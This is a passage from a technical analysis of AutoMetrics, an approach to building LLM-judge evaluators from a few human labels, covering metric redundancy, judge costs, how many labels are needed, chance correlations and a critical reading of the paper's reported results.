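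A larger pool adds few judge calls, so there is little reason to keep k small when labels are plentiful. With a few dozen labels, a smaller pool of generated metrics is cheaper and safer.

### Why extra metrics can add so little

Because AutoMetrics selects metrics by their individual correlations with the labels, it can keep near-duplicates. Suppose a pool contains three metrics with these correlations:

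| | Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With n = 2, AutoMetrics would keep A and B. An equal-weight sum of the two correlates with the labels at

(0.50 + 0.48) / √(2 + 2 × 0.9) = 0.50,

so B adds a call for every output and almost no accuracy. A and C together would reach

(0.50 + 0.40) / √2 = 0.64.

C is the weakest of the three, but it measures something that A misses.

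Keeping all three metrics doesn't fully solve the problem. With one-component PLS weights, their combined correlation would be 0.62, which is lower than A and C achieve without B. Even with the best possible weights, adding B to A and C would raise the correlation by less than 0.01.

A formula shows how overlap limits larger sets. If n metrics each have a correlation of r with the labels and ρ with one another, their equal-weight sum has a correlation of

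r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

with the labels. For r = 0.4, this gives:

| n | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The first three metrics provide most of the possible gain if the metrics overlap heavily, but even the twentieth still helps if they overlap little. The flat averages in the results for n suggest considerable overlap. Real sets do worse than the formula predicts because AutoMetrics takes the strongest metrics first, so each later one is usually weaker as well as partly redundant. That could explain why τ falls on HelpSteer2 as n grows.

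### What different metrics cost

Metrics differ widely in the memory and time they need, which the count n doesn't capture. The largest reward model in the bank has 70 billion parameters and needs about 130 GB of graphics memory, more than many single processors have. BLEU needs none, and in timings by Ryan and colleagues it ran about 150 times faster than that model. But simple formulas can also be slow. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into a reference text, was the slowest metric in the bank and took 25 times as long as the large reward model.

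The published evaluator for chatbot responses contains that 70-billion-parameter reward model and a smaller one with 3 billion parameters. The smaller model needs about 6 GB of memory and ran 17 times faster, and its weight is 0.170, against 0.205 for the larger model. In the evaluator for code suggestions, the smaller model has the larger weight. Dropping the 70-billion-parameter model would remove only one metric but most of the hardware cost. A developer could use held-out labels to check how much accuracy this loses.

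Judge prompts also vary in length. A single-criterion prompt contains one output and a short description of the task and the criterion. The example-based judge for chatbot responses also has ten rated examples in its prompt. If each example is about as long as the output being scored, the judge processes eleven texts per call instead of one.

The choice of judge model can matter more than any of this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive models make 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to one text. At the prices they paid, 10,000 new outputs would cost roughly:

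| Judge | Per 1,000 calls | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | $4 | $18 | $74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | $8 | $42 | $167 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.12 | $41 | $206 | $823 |

These figures depend on the length of the texts and on how much the model reasons before it answers, but the most expensive judge costs 11 times as much as the cheapest, while twenty metrics cost only four times as much as five. A cheaper judge can reach the same conclusions. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric on three AI research assistants, one judge was five to six times cheaper than another and ranked the assistants in the same order.

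However, the developer should choose the judge before setup, because Ryan and colleagues found that metrics generated with one model performed worse when run with another. Repeating the setup with 2,400 calls to Luna would cost less than a dollar at these prices.

Human labels can easily be the largest expense. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses a figure of $5 per human judgment. At that price, 80 labels cost $400, over twenty times as much as running five Luna metrics on 10,000 outputs. For a project of this size with a cheap judge, the main reason to keep five metrics rather than twenty is that the extra fifteen don't reliably improve the results. With a million outputs, cost is also a serious reason, because the extra metrics would add about $5,500.

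### Selecting for cost and overlap

A developer could build these costs into the selection by charging for each metric. The aim is then to find the set S that maximises

R(S) − Σ cⱼ,

where R(S) is the correlation between the combined score and the labels, and the sum adds up the charges for the metrics in S. The charge cⱼ is the smallest improvement in correlation that would justify running metric j. A large reward model could have a higher charge than a short judge prompt.

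With a penalty of 0.02 per metric in the earlier example, A alone scores 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. A with B scores 0.46, all three together score 0.56, and A with C scores highest at 0.60.

This search needs no new judge calls, because the judge has already scored every labelled output on every candidate metric. But a pool of 30 contains 142,506 different sets of five, and some will fit a small sample by luck. *Forward selection* tries only 140 combinations to choose five metrics. It starts with the best single metric, adds whichever metric improves the combined prediction most, and repeats until the improvement no longer justifies the cost of running another metric. In the example, it picks A and then C. MetaMetrics works in the opposite direction, dropping one metric at a time.

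With few labels, forward selection can favor a useless metric over a useful near-duplicate. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.50 with 80 labels and the pool also contains 20 useless metrics. The best of these would typically appear, by chance, to raise the correlation to about 0.53, because pure noise doesn't overlap with A. The near-duplicate B measures something people care about, but it would appear to add almost nothing. With 37 labels, the best useless metric would appear to raise the correlation to about 0.57. The developer should therefore measure each improvement on labels that the fit didn't use, for instance by cross-validation. Ranking by individual correlation wastes calls on duplicates, but it is less likely to replace a useful duplicate with noise. Ryan and colleagues don't test forward selection or a charge per metric.

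Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, did make the size of the set part of the problem, although for pass/fail checks instead of scores. A language model reads the successive versions of a developer's prompt and writes a check for each instruction that the developer added or changed. An output fails if it fails any of the selected checks. SPADE looks for the smallest set of checks that meets two conditions on the labelled outputs:

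- It catches at least 60% of the bad outputs.
- It wrongly fails at most 25% of the good ones.

Integer programming, a standard method for making many yes-or-no choices under such limits, finds the set in about a second.

The experiments covered nine applications with about 75 labelled examples each. The baseline kept every check that wrongly failed at most 25% of the good outputs when used alone. For an application that suggests outfits, 67 checks met this limit, but together they failed 88% of the good outputs. Judging checks one at a time can therefore go badly wrong when the final result depends on all of them together. A weighted sum is less prone to this problem because one bad metric can't reject an output alone.

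The smallest sets contained one to four checks, out of 15 to 106 candidates. Shankar and colleagues concluded that these sets were often too small. The labels included an average of 34 bad outputs per application, too few to cover every way of failing, so SPADE discarded useful checks for failures that hadn't yet occurred. A second version therefore tries to leave out a check only if a selected one would catch all the same failures. GPT-4 decides which checks are redundant in this sense by reading them, and 82% of the redundancies it identified were correct.

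The second version kept 42% of the candidates on average and wrongly failed 10% of good outputs, compared with 56% and 32% for the baseline. The paper's summary describes these differences as 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false failures, but both are percentage points. Shankar and colleagues measured the error rates on the same examples they used for selection, so the rates on new outputs would probably be higher.

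AutoMetrics could borrow the idea of checking for overlap in wording as well as in scores. A language model could probably recognise that the two travel-plan metrics about local culture are near-duplicates, with one or two calls during setup. Scores alone are less reliable evidence of overlap. A criterion about accuracy and one about harmful advice might agree on all 80 labelled outputs only because none of them was harmful.

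### Scoring all the criteria in one call

The running cost grows in proportion to n only if each metric needs its own call. A developer could instead put all the selected criteria in one prompt and ask for a score on each, which would reduce 50,000 calls to 10,000 at n = 5. Combining prompts wouldn't work for reward models, and an example-based judge would still need its own prompt.

When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the judge's score for one can depend on the others. For example, a judge might score accuracy differently if the prompt also asks about tone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference*. Rao and Callison-Burch designed Autorubric to reduce this risk by making a separate call for each criterion.

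In their later study, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two approaches on nine sets of texts with human judgments, including student essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Scoring all the criteria together reduced the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021, but costs fell much less:

| Judge | Separate calls | One call per text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
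| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Joint calls cut the judges' input text by about two-thirds but their output by only about a third, because the judges still had to reason about every criterion and explain each verdict. Output accounted for 56% to 79% of the cost of separate calls. For Luna and DeepSeek, caching also made the repeated instructions cheaper. Without caching, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint ones.

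The saving from scoring all the criteria in one call tends to grow with the number of criteria. On a set of conversations with ten criteria each, separate calls to Gemini cost 2.47 times as much as a single call, so ten criteria in one call cost about as much as four in separate calls. The running cost still rises with n, but more slowly than the simple formula implies.

Joint scoring changed accuracy little on average. Of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets of texts), 16 showed practically equal accuracy and seven were inconclusive. Joint scoring clearly raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini on student essays, by about 6 percentage points. It clearly lowered Luna's accuracy on answers to general questions, by 5.3 points, and Gemini's on HelpSteer2, by 4.5 points. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that work with images as well as text, joint scoring also affected some models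 more than others.

Switching from separate to joint scoring changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's, even though accuracy was similar. Some of this is randomness, since sending an identical joint request twice changed 14%, 7% and 12%. But for all three judges, switching methods changed significantly more verdicts than repeating the request did.

If an AutoMetrics developer scores 30 criteria together, keeps five and then scores those five together, the scores may shift because the other 25 are gone. The developer should score the labelled outputs again with the final prompt before fitting the weights, which takes only N more calls. Joint scoring could also make the scores for different criteria more alike if the judge's overall assessment of an output affects all of them. Each metric would then add less information to the others, even if it stayed just as accurate.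 Rao and Callison-Burch don't measure this.

They also tested two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning and handle all the criteria for a text in one request. One of them, Jev, made the 5,003 judgments for $0.063, a twenty-ninth of what Luna cost with separate calls. Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another four. At that price, scoring 10,000 outputs on 20 criteria would cost about $2.50, so cost would hardly limit n. But these tests measured agreement with people on individual criteria, and nobody has yet shown that a regression on such scores predicts overall ratings equally well.

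Adding a decision model to an LLM judge on the same criterion helps less than one might expect. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the most accurate single judge. Two judges on one criterion are much like A and B in the earlier example, even when they are very different kinds of model.

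But they can save money. In simulations, Jev judged everything first and passed only its uncertain cases to an LLM judge. On seven of the nine sets of texts, this matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

### Repeating calls where scores vary

A developer can also use extra calls to ask the same judge the same question again and average the answers. The formula for overlapping metrics also applies here, with ρ as the correlation between the judge's repeated scores for the same outputs. In Rao and Callison-Burch's repeated joint requests, agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 on a measure similar to a correlation. At ρ = 0.8, averaging five repeats raises a correlation of 0.40 with the labels to 0.44. Averaging five different criteria that each correlate at 0.40 with the labels and at 0.5 with one another would raise it to 0.52. A different criterion is therefore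 usually a better use of a call than a repeat, if the developer has one that predicts the labels about as well.

Repeats are more useful when they go to the outputs that need them. Saha and colleagues treat each score as the judge's average score for that output plus random noise, and the amount of noise differs between outputs. A judge may score a short factual answer the same way every time but waver over advice on leadership. With a fixed budget, their method gives each new call to the output with the largest

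σᵢ² / nᵢ,

where σᵢ² is the variance of the judge's scores for output i and nᵢ is the number of calls it has had so far. This ratio is the variance of the average score. The number of calls for each output ends up roughly proportional to its variance.

Suppose three outputs have variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, and the budget is 20 calls. The method gives them 1, 4 and 15 calls. Each average then has a variance of 0.1, or a standard error of 0.32. Equal allocation would need 15 calls per output, or 45 in total, to make the worst estimate this precise.

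The variances aren't known in advance, so the method first makes a few calls for every output to estimate them. It then allocates the remaining calls using cautious upper estimates, so that an output doesn't get too few calls just because its first few scores happened to agree. On HelpSteer2 and a dataset of summaries, the method matched the worst-case error of the closest practical alternative with almost half as many calls.

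The saving applies only to developers who already plan to repeat calls, since the method starts with several calls for every output. Repetition removes only random noise. If a judge consistently gives long answers higher scores than they deserve, an average of twenty scores will have the same bias.

Saha and colleagues divide calls among outputs, but a similar approach could divide them among the criteria for one output. The weighted total is most precise when each criterion gets calls in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its repeated scores. AutoMetrics' weights are nearly equal, so most of the repeats would go to the criteria on which the judge is least consistent.

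## How many human labels are enough

Ryan and colleagues recommend 80 to 100 labels for AutoMetrics. They built evaluators from training sets of different sizes and measured Kendall's τ for each evaluator on the full test set.

### The learning curves

Three of the five datasets were large enough for the experiment. The number of human labels, N, was 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 for SimpEval's simplified sentences. HelpSteer2's chatbot responses and RealHumanEval's code suggestions were also tested at 320 and 640. At each size, AutoMetrics was tested with generated metrics only and with the full bank of existing metrics.

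The average τ levels off after about 80 labels in both settings and on all three datasets. Ryan and colleagues attribute most of the weaker performance below 80 to the high variance of regression on so few labels. Beyond 80, the full bank settles at a higher τ than generated metrics alone on every dataset.

A plateau means only that more labels no longer help this method. On RealHumanEval, evaluators fitted to the full training set still reach a τ of only about 0.15. Ryan and colleagues accept that better ways of generating metrics or learning from them might benefit from more data. With 640 labels, for example, a developer could select from a much larger candidate pool or fit a regression that accounts for overlap between metrics.

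According to the paper's summary, AutoMetrics requires fewer than 100 labels. The main results on EvalGen's product descriptions and CoGym's travel plans did use fewer than 100, but Ryan and colleagues don't state how many they used on the other three datasets. Those results probably used the full training sets, since the code's documentation lists no setting for the number of labels in the main experiments' script, and the scaling experiments have separate scripts. If the training sets make up just over half of each dataset, as they do for the two small ones, they contain roughly 200, 3,000 and 11,000 labels. For these three datasets, support for the claim of fewer than 100 comes from the learning curves.

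### Chance correlations among many candidates

AutoMetrics selects the metrics that correlate most strongly with the training labels. A useless metric has a true correlation of zero, but in a sample of N labels its Pearson correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of

1 / √(N − 1).

Among 30 independent useless metrics, the largest correlation, ignoring sign, is typically about 2.3 standard deviations from zero:

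| Labels | Standard deviation | Largest of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 160 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 640 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

To compare these figures with a τ, we can convert it to a Pearson correlation using r = sin(πτ/2), which holds when both variables follow a normal distribution. A τ of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and a τ of 0.15 to about 0.23. So even with 40 labels, a metric with a true τ of 0.30 would usually score higher than the best of 30 useless metrics does by chance. If the true τ were 0.15, the metric would usually score lower than the best useless one with 80 labels, and would need about 100 to match it.

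Combining several metrics that correlate with the labels by chance makes the problem worse. Suppose AutoMetrics kept the best five of 30 useless metrics, with whatever signs they happened to have. By a rough calculation, their weighted sum would correlate with the training labels at about 0.56 for N = 40 and 0.42 for N = 80, but its correlation on new outputs would be zero.

Ryan and colleagues add a warning to their reports when a recommended metric's correlation with the human labels is not statistically significant (p > 0.05). The warning can catch some bad metrics, but a significance test is too lenient when run on the same labels used to select the metric. Of 30 independent useless metrics, 1.5 would pass on average, and there is a 79% chance that at least one would.

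The RealHumanEval curve levels off at 80 labels even though τ is only 0.15 there. A likely reason is that most of the metrics generated for this task are slightly useful. Single criteria averaged a τ of 0.115, so even five chosen at random would perform fairly well. Selection errors do more harm when the pool mixes useful metrics with useless ones.

### Existing metrics and small training sets

The bank of existing metrics can create such a mixture. Ryan and colleagues compared three versions of the pool, each time keeping five metrics. These are the values of τ on the development data:

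| Dataset | Existing only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGym (37 training labels) | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |
| EvalGen (57 training labels) | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| SimpEval | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |

Adding the bank lowered τ on the two smallest training sets. This fits Ryan and colleagues' explanation that some existing metrics match a small set of ratings by chance. If 13 existing metrics in the pool were useless for travel plans, the highest correlation among them on 37 labels would typically be about 0.33. That is enough to displace a generated metric with a true correlation of 0.3, or a better one whose correlation happened to be low on those 37 plans.

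The explanation is plausible, but these two datasets are weak evidence for it. Even if all 35 travel plans outside the training set had been development data, the τ of a useless evaluator would have a standard deviation of 0.12, which is larger than the 0.104 gap between the two pools. Comparing the pools on the same plans is more precise, but not precise enough to settle the question. The learning curve for RealHumanEval gives some separate support, since generated metrics alone also beat the full bank there at 10 and 20 labels. With thousands of labels, the full bank does better.

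AutoMetrics therefore leaves out the bank by default when a user provides fewer than 80 training labels, or fewer than 100 in the released package. This default is based on learning curves that use test data, so it is an exception to the policy of not basing design decisions on the test sets. It probably has little effect on the main results, because the two datasets small enough for the rule to apply weren't part of the learning-curve experiment.

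The rule is sensible for unfamiliar tasks, but a developer with 60 rated chatbot responses might do better to add one good reward model by hand, since the bank was probably useful on HelpSteer2 because of its reward models. Adding one candidate with a good record is far less likely to produce a chance match with the ratings than adding 13 or more unfamiliar ones.

### Repeated cases and rare failures

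Eighty labels provide less information if many come from the same few cases. The airline agent's 200 labelled runs, for example, covered only 25 tasks. Ryan and colleagues ran each task eight times with settings that add little or no randomness, which probably made many of the eight runs alike.

A standard correction gives the approximate number of independent labels:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ab),

where m is the number of runs per task, a is the correlation between the labels of two runs of the same task, and b is the same correlation for the metric's scores. If a and b are both 0.8, the 200 runs are worth 200/(1 + 7 × 0.64), or about 36 independent labels. The largest chance correlation among 30 useless metrics would then be about 0.39, compared with 0.16 for 200 independent labels.

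Similarly, a developer may learn a lot about four programmers from 80 suggestions they accepted or rejected, but little about anyone else. A developer who can collect only 80 labels should therefore spread them over as many prompts and users as possible.

When the labels are thumbs up or down, the balance between the two also matters. Suppose a metric's average score is one standard deviation higher for good outputs than for bad ones. Its correlation with the labels is 0.45 if half the outputs are bad, but falls to 0.21 if only 5% are. That is below the 0.26 that the best of 30 useless metrics would reach by chance with 80 labels. Only four of those 80 outputs would be bad, too few for generating many criteria about what goes wrong. The product descriptions avoid this problem because 49 of the 100 are bad. When failures are rare, the developer can look for likely failures and add them to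 the training set.

### Noisy labels and the limit they set

A developer can also have plenty of labels that are individually unreliable. Suppose two raters' scores for the same outputs correlate at R, and their disagreements are random. If a metric has a correlation of r with the average opinion of many raters, its expected correlation with a single rater's scores is

r√R.

With R = 0.5, a metric that matched the average opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with one rater, equivalent to a τ of 0.50. More labels make the estimated weights more precise, but they can't raise this limit because individual ratings remain just as unpredictable.

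Averaging several ratings of each output does raise the limit. The average of three such raters has a reliability of 3R/(1 + 2R) = 0.75, so the highest possible correlation becomes 0.87. But for training, a developer with a fixed budget usually does better to collect one rating each for more outputs. Here are two ways to spend 120 ratings when R = 0.5 and a metric's correlation with the average opinion is 0.4:

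| | Expected correlation with the labels | Standard deviation of a useless metric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 outputs, one rating each | 0.28 | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| 40 outputs, three ratings each | 0.35 | 0.16 | 2.2 |

The useful metric correlates less with single ratings, but it is easier to distinguish from the useless ones. This assumes that rating a new output costs the same as rating an old one a second time.

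Repeated ratings are more valuable in the test set, where they show how well people agree with one another. Without that information, a τ of 0.3 could mean a poor evaluator or a task on which people have very different tastes. *Judge's Verdict*, a study of judges that mark the accuracy of answers, compares agreement between a judge and people with agreement among people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses Cohen's κ, which is

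κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The average κ between human raters was 0.801. A judge counts as human-like if its average κ is within one standard deviation of this value. With two equally common labels, a κ of 0.8 means 90% agreement. Travellers probably agree much less about travel plans, so the same standard would be unrealistic there.

### Correcting a holistic judge

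A developer with few labels doesn't have to learn new criteria. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use them to correct the scores of a holistic judge. Their method, Bridge, has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score, either directly from the model or by asking it for 50 judgments and counting.
2. Convert those probabilities into a single number, Z, that represents how good the judge considers the output.
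3. Fit an ordinal logistic regression that predicts the human rating from Z.

For a thumbs up or down, Z is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of a thumbs up. The model is

P(human thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Z/β − α))),

where β corrects the judge's overconfidence or underconfidence and α corrects its leniency or harshness. Say the labels give β = 2 and α = 0.6. If the judge gives a product description a 90% chance of being good, then Z = 2.2 and the corrected probability is 62%. A judge's probability of 50% becomes 35%.

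For ratings on five levels, the basic model estimates only five numbers, β and the four cut-offs between levels. It doesn't search through 30 candidates, so chance matches are much less likely. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it with six judge models on two datasets, one of rated responses and one of preferences between two responses, using 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels. On average across the judges, the model consistently improved accuracy and made the predicted probabilities more realistic. Adding human-rated examples to the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

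However, the basic correction can't repair a bad ranking. As long as β is positive, a higher Z gives a higher corrected score, so the outputs stay in the same order and τ doesn't change. τ can be slightly higher than with the judge's whole-number scores, because Z breaks ties. If a judge gives higher scores to product descriptions that quote complaints, those descriptions will still score higher after the correction.

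Bridge can change the order if the model also includes features of the output, such as length or creativity. With much larger samples, Maia Polo and colleagues found that LLM judges valued long responses less than people did, and in the preference data they also valued creative responses less. The researchers left these features out of their experiment with few labels because such features are hard to use with a small training set. Adding them brings back the problem of many predictors and makes Bridge more like AutoMetrics with a holistic judge as one of the metrics.

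Bridge therefore suits a developer whose judge already ranks outputs well but is too generous, too harsh or too confident. Regression on generated criteria is more useful when the judge ranks them poorly. The developer can check which problem they have by computing the holistic judge's τ on the labels before building anything.

### Correcting an average score

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how good a system is on average, for instance to decide whether a new prompt is better than the old one. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, has a judge score every output and people rate a random subset. In the simplest case, the estimate is

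average judge score on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the subset.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 product descriptions. People also grade a random subset and pass 60% of it, while the judge passes 78% of the same subset. The judge's pass rate is 18 points too high on the subset, so the estimate of the share people would pass among all 2,000 is 80 − 18 = 62%. Because the subset is random, this correction removes the judge's bias even if the judge is poor.

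A good judge reduces the number of human ratings needed. Let n* be the number that would give the desired precision without a judge, M the number of outputs the judge scores, and ρ² the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. Rearranging Kim's formula, the number of human ratings needed is

M / (1 + (M/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)).

For n* = 200, M = 2,000 and ρ² = 0.70, this gives 65 human labels. Scoring more outputs with the judge can't reduce that number below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

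But a ρ² of 0.70 requires a correlation of 0.84, far stronger than those in the AutoMetrics experiments. A τ of 0.30 corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.2. The developer would then need 163 human ratings with 2,000 judge scores, and at least about 160 however many judge scores were added.

*The RAT* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to judge systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. The judge recognised most successes but also passed many failures, and even large numbers of its judgments couldn't replace a modest number of human ones. Kim's formula helps explain why. If 60% of outputs are good, and a judge passes 95% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, its verdicts explain only 27% of the variance in the human labels. Unlimited judge scores would then reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 27%.

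Evaluators can also collect more human ratings where the judge is weakest. Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, and the judge explains 80% of the variance in one and 30% in the other. To match the precision of 200 human ratings alone, the best plan needs 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101, so the saving is small even though the groups differ greatly.

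Kim's method could use an AutoMetrics evaluator as the judge, but the correction needs human labels that weren't used to train the evaluator. An evaluator fits its training labels better than new ones, so comparing its scores with those training labels would make it seem more accurate than it is.

### Labels for an honest test

The recommended 80 labels are all for training, so the developer needs more labels for a test set to find out whether the evaluator works. A developer who accepts the default settings can skip the development set.

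The table shows approximate 95% intervals for an evaluator that scores τ = 0.30 on test sets of different sizes, assuming independent outputs, normally distributed scores and no ties:

| Test outputs | Interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

With 50 outputs, the developer can be fairly confident that the evaluator beats chance, but it might order anywhere from 56% to 74% of pairs correctly. Halving that range takes about four times as many labels.

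Comparing two evaluators on 50 outputs is also hard. The usual method is a *bootstrap*. The developer draws 50 outputs from the test set at random, allowing repeats, computes τ for each evaluator and records the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. If the errors in the two values of τ correlate at 0.5, the interval for the difference is about as wide as for a single τ, roughly ±0.17, so a real improvement of 0.05 would usually go undetected.

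The test outputs should be a random sample of what the evaluator will score in use, even if the developer added extra failures to the training set. They should also come from different prompts than the training outputs, or a method can do well on the test partly because it has already seen the prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues had rated responses from four models for each prompt, and they kept all four in the same part of the data. If the evaluator will serve new users, no traveller should appear in both parts either.

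The developer should set the test labels aside before generating any criteria. If the developer waits until just before the regression to split the data, the model may already have written its criteria from the test outputs and their ratings, and an example-based judge could have some of those ratings in its prompt.

Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable. If a developer tries ten equally good evaluators on the same 50 outputs and reports the highest τ, that τ will be too high by up to about 0.14 on average. The inflation is smaller if the evaluators share most of their metrics.

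With only 100 labels, a split of 80 and 20 leaves a very wide interval. Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of the labels. Each group of 20 tests an evaluator built from the other 80, so all 100 are used for testing. The developer must generate the criteria again in each round, which makes setup about five times as expensive, but with a cheap judge this still costs far less than 100 more labels. The five evaluators may have different criteria and scales, so the developer should compute τ within each group and average the results. This average estimates how well the procedure works with 80 labels. The developer can then build the final evaluator from all 100.

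## How well the learned metric matches human judgement

A learned metric can be valid in three senses:

- It agrees with human ratings, so it puts outputs in much the same order as people do.
- It responds to quality, so its score falls when an output gets worse and barely moves when only the wording changes.
- It stays useful under optimisation, when a developer uses the score to improve a system.

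A metric can meet one of these standards and fail another. Word count would agree with people's ratings of chatbot responses if the better responses happened to be longer. But padding a response would raise its score, and a developer who optimised a chatbot for word count would get long responses instead of good ones.

### Agreement on five datasets

Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with five baselines on their test data. Three of the baselines don't use a judge model: the existing metric that did best on validation data, MetaMetrics (here an XGBoost combination of existing metrics), and a small language model fine-tuned on the ratings. The other two are a holistic judge, which gets the instructions originally written for the human annotators, and DnA-Eval, in which a model picks three dimensions and their weights. All figures are Kendall's τ with 95% confidence intervals over five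 runs. These are the results for the baselines without a judge model:

| Dataset | Best existing metric | MetaMetrics | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.127 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.08 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.204 ± 0.00 | 0.039 ± 0.03 |
| EvalGen | 0.193 ± 0.00 | −0.214 ± 0.01 | 0.054 ± 0.05 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.049 ± 0.06 |
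| CoGym | 0.074 ± 0.00 | −0.119 ± 0.02 | 0.223 ± 0.20 |

The methods that use a judge model did better on the whole:

| Judge model | Dataset | Holistic judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | SimpEval | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.234 ± 0.03 | 0.321 ± 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | HelpSteer2 | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.324 ± 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | EvalGen | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.334 ± 0.06 |
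| GPT-4o mini | RealHumanEval | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.160 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | CoGym | 0.199 ± 0.13 | 0.185 ± 0.10 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | SimpEval | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.042 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | HelpSteer2 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | EvalGen | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.382 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | RealHumanEval | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.145 ± 0.00 |
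| Qwen3-32B | CoGym | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.353 ± 0.25 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest τ on all five datasets, but it beats the best baseline by a wide margin only on EvalGen, where the gap is 0.110. On the other four, the gap is between 0.007 and 0.022. Even with a gap of 0.022, AutoMetrics puts only about one more pair in a hundred in the right order than the baseline does.

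The paper also describes AutoMetrics as the best option regardless of the dataset or the underlying model, but the results with GPT-4o mini contradict this. On HelpSteer2, AutoMetrics comes just behind the best existing metric. On CoGym, its τ is −0.034, slightly worse than random ordering, while the holistic judge reaches 0.199.

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 33.4% over an LLM judge, reported for EvalGen, but the published EvalGen numbers give different percentages. The correlation rises from 0.272 to 0.382 with Qwen3-32B, an improvement of 40%, and from 0.161 to 0.334 with GPT-4o mini, an improvement of 107%. The 33.4% may be a copying error, since its digits match AutoMetrics' τ of 0.334 with GPT-4o mini. Relative gains are also a poor way to compare small correlations. On RealHumanEval with Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics' τ is nearly six times the holistic judge's, but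 this means it orders only six more pairs in a hundred correctly.

Ryan and colleagues also write that AutoMetrics beats all baselines by more than the 95% confidence interval, except on HelpSteer2 and CoGym. With Qwen3-32B, this is true only if we ignore the baselines' own intervals. On EvalGen, the holistic judge's interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.40 and AutoMetrics' from 0.33 to 0.43. Averages with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, but by a rough calculation this gap is only about 2.2 times its standard error, and with five runs per method it would have to be about 2.6 times to be significant. The intervals on SimpEval also overlap. On RealHumanEval, the lead over the best existing metric is clear but tiny.

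These intervals also don't account for chance in which outputs are in the test set, and the CoGym results suggest that this matters a lot. In a separate experiment on validation data, the criteria, rubrics and optimised judges that GPT-4o mini produced for travel plans had average τ values between 0.45 and 0.51. A combination of such metrics scored −0.034 on the test plans. Some of that drop may be overfitting, but much of it is probably chance, since there were only a handful of plans. The τ of 0.365 with Qwen3-32B is uncertain for the same reasons.

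### Comparison with a judge that also learns from labels

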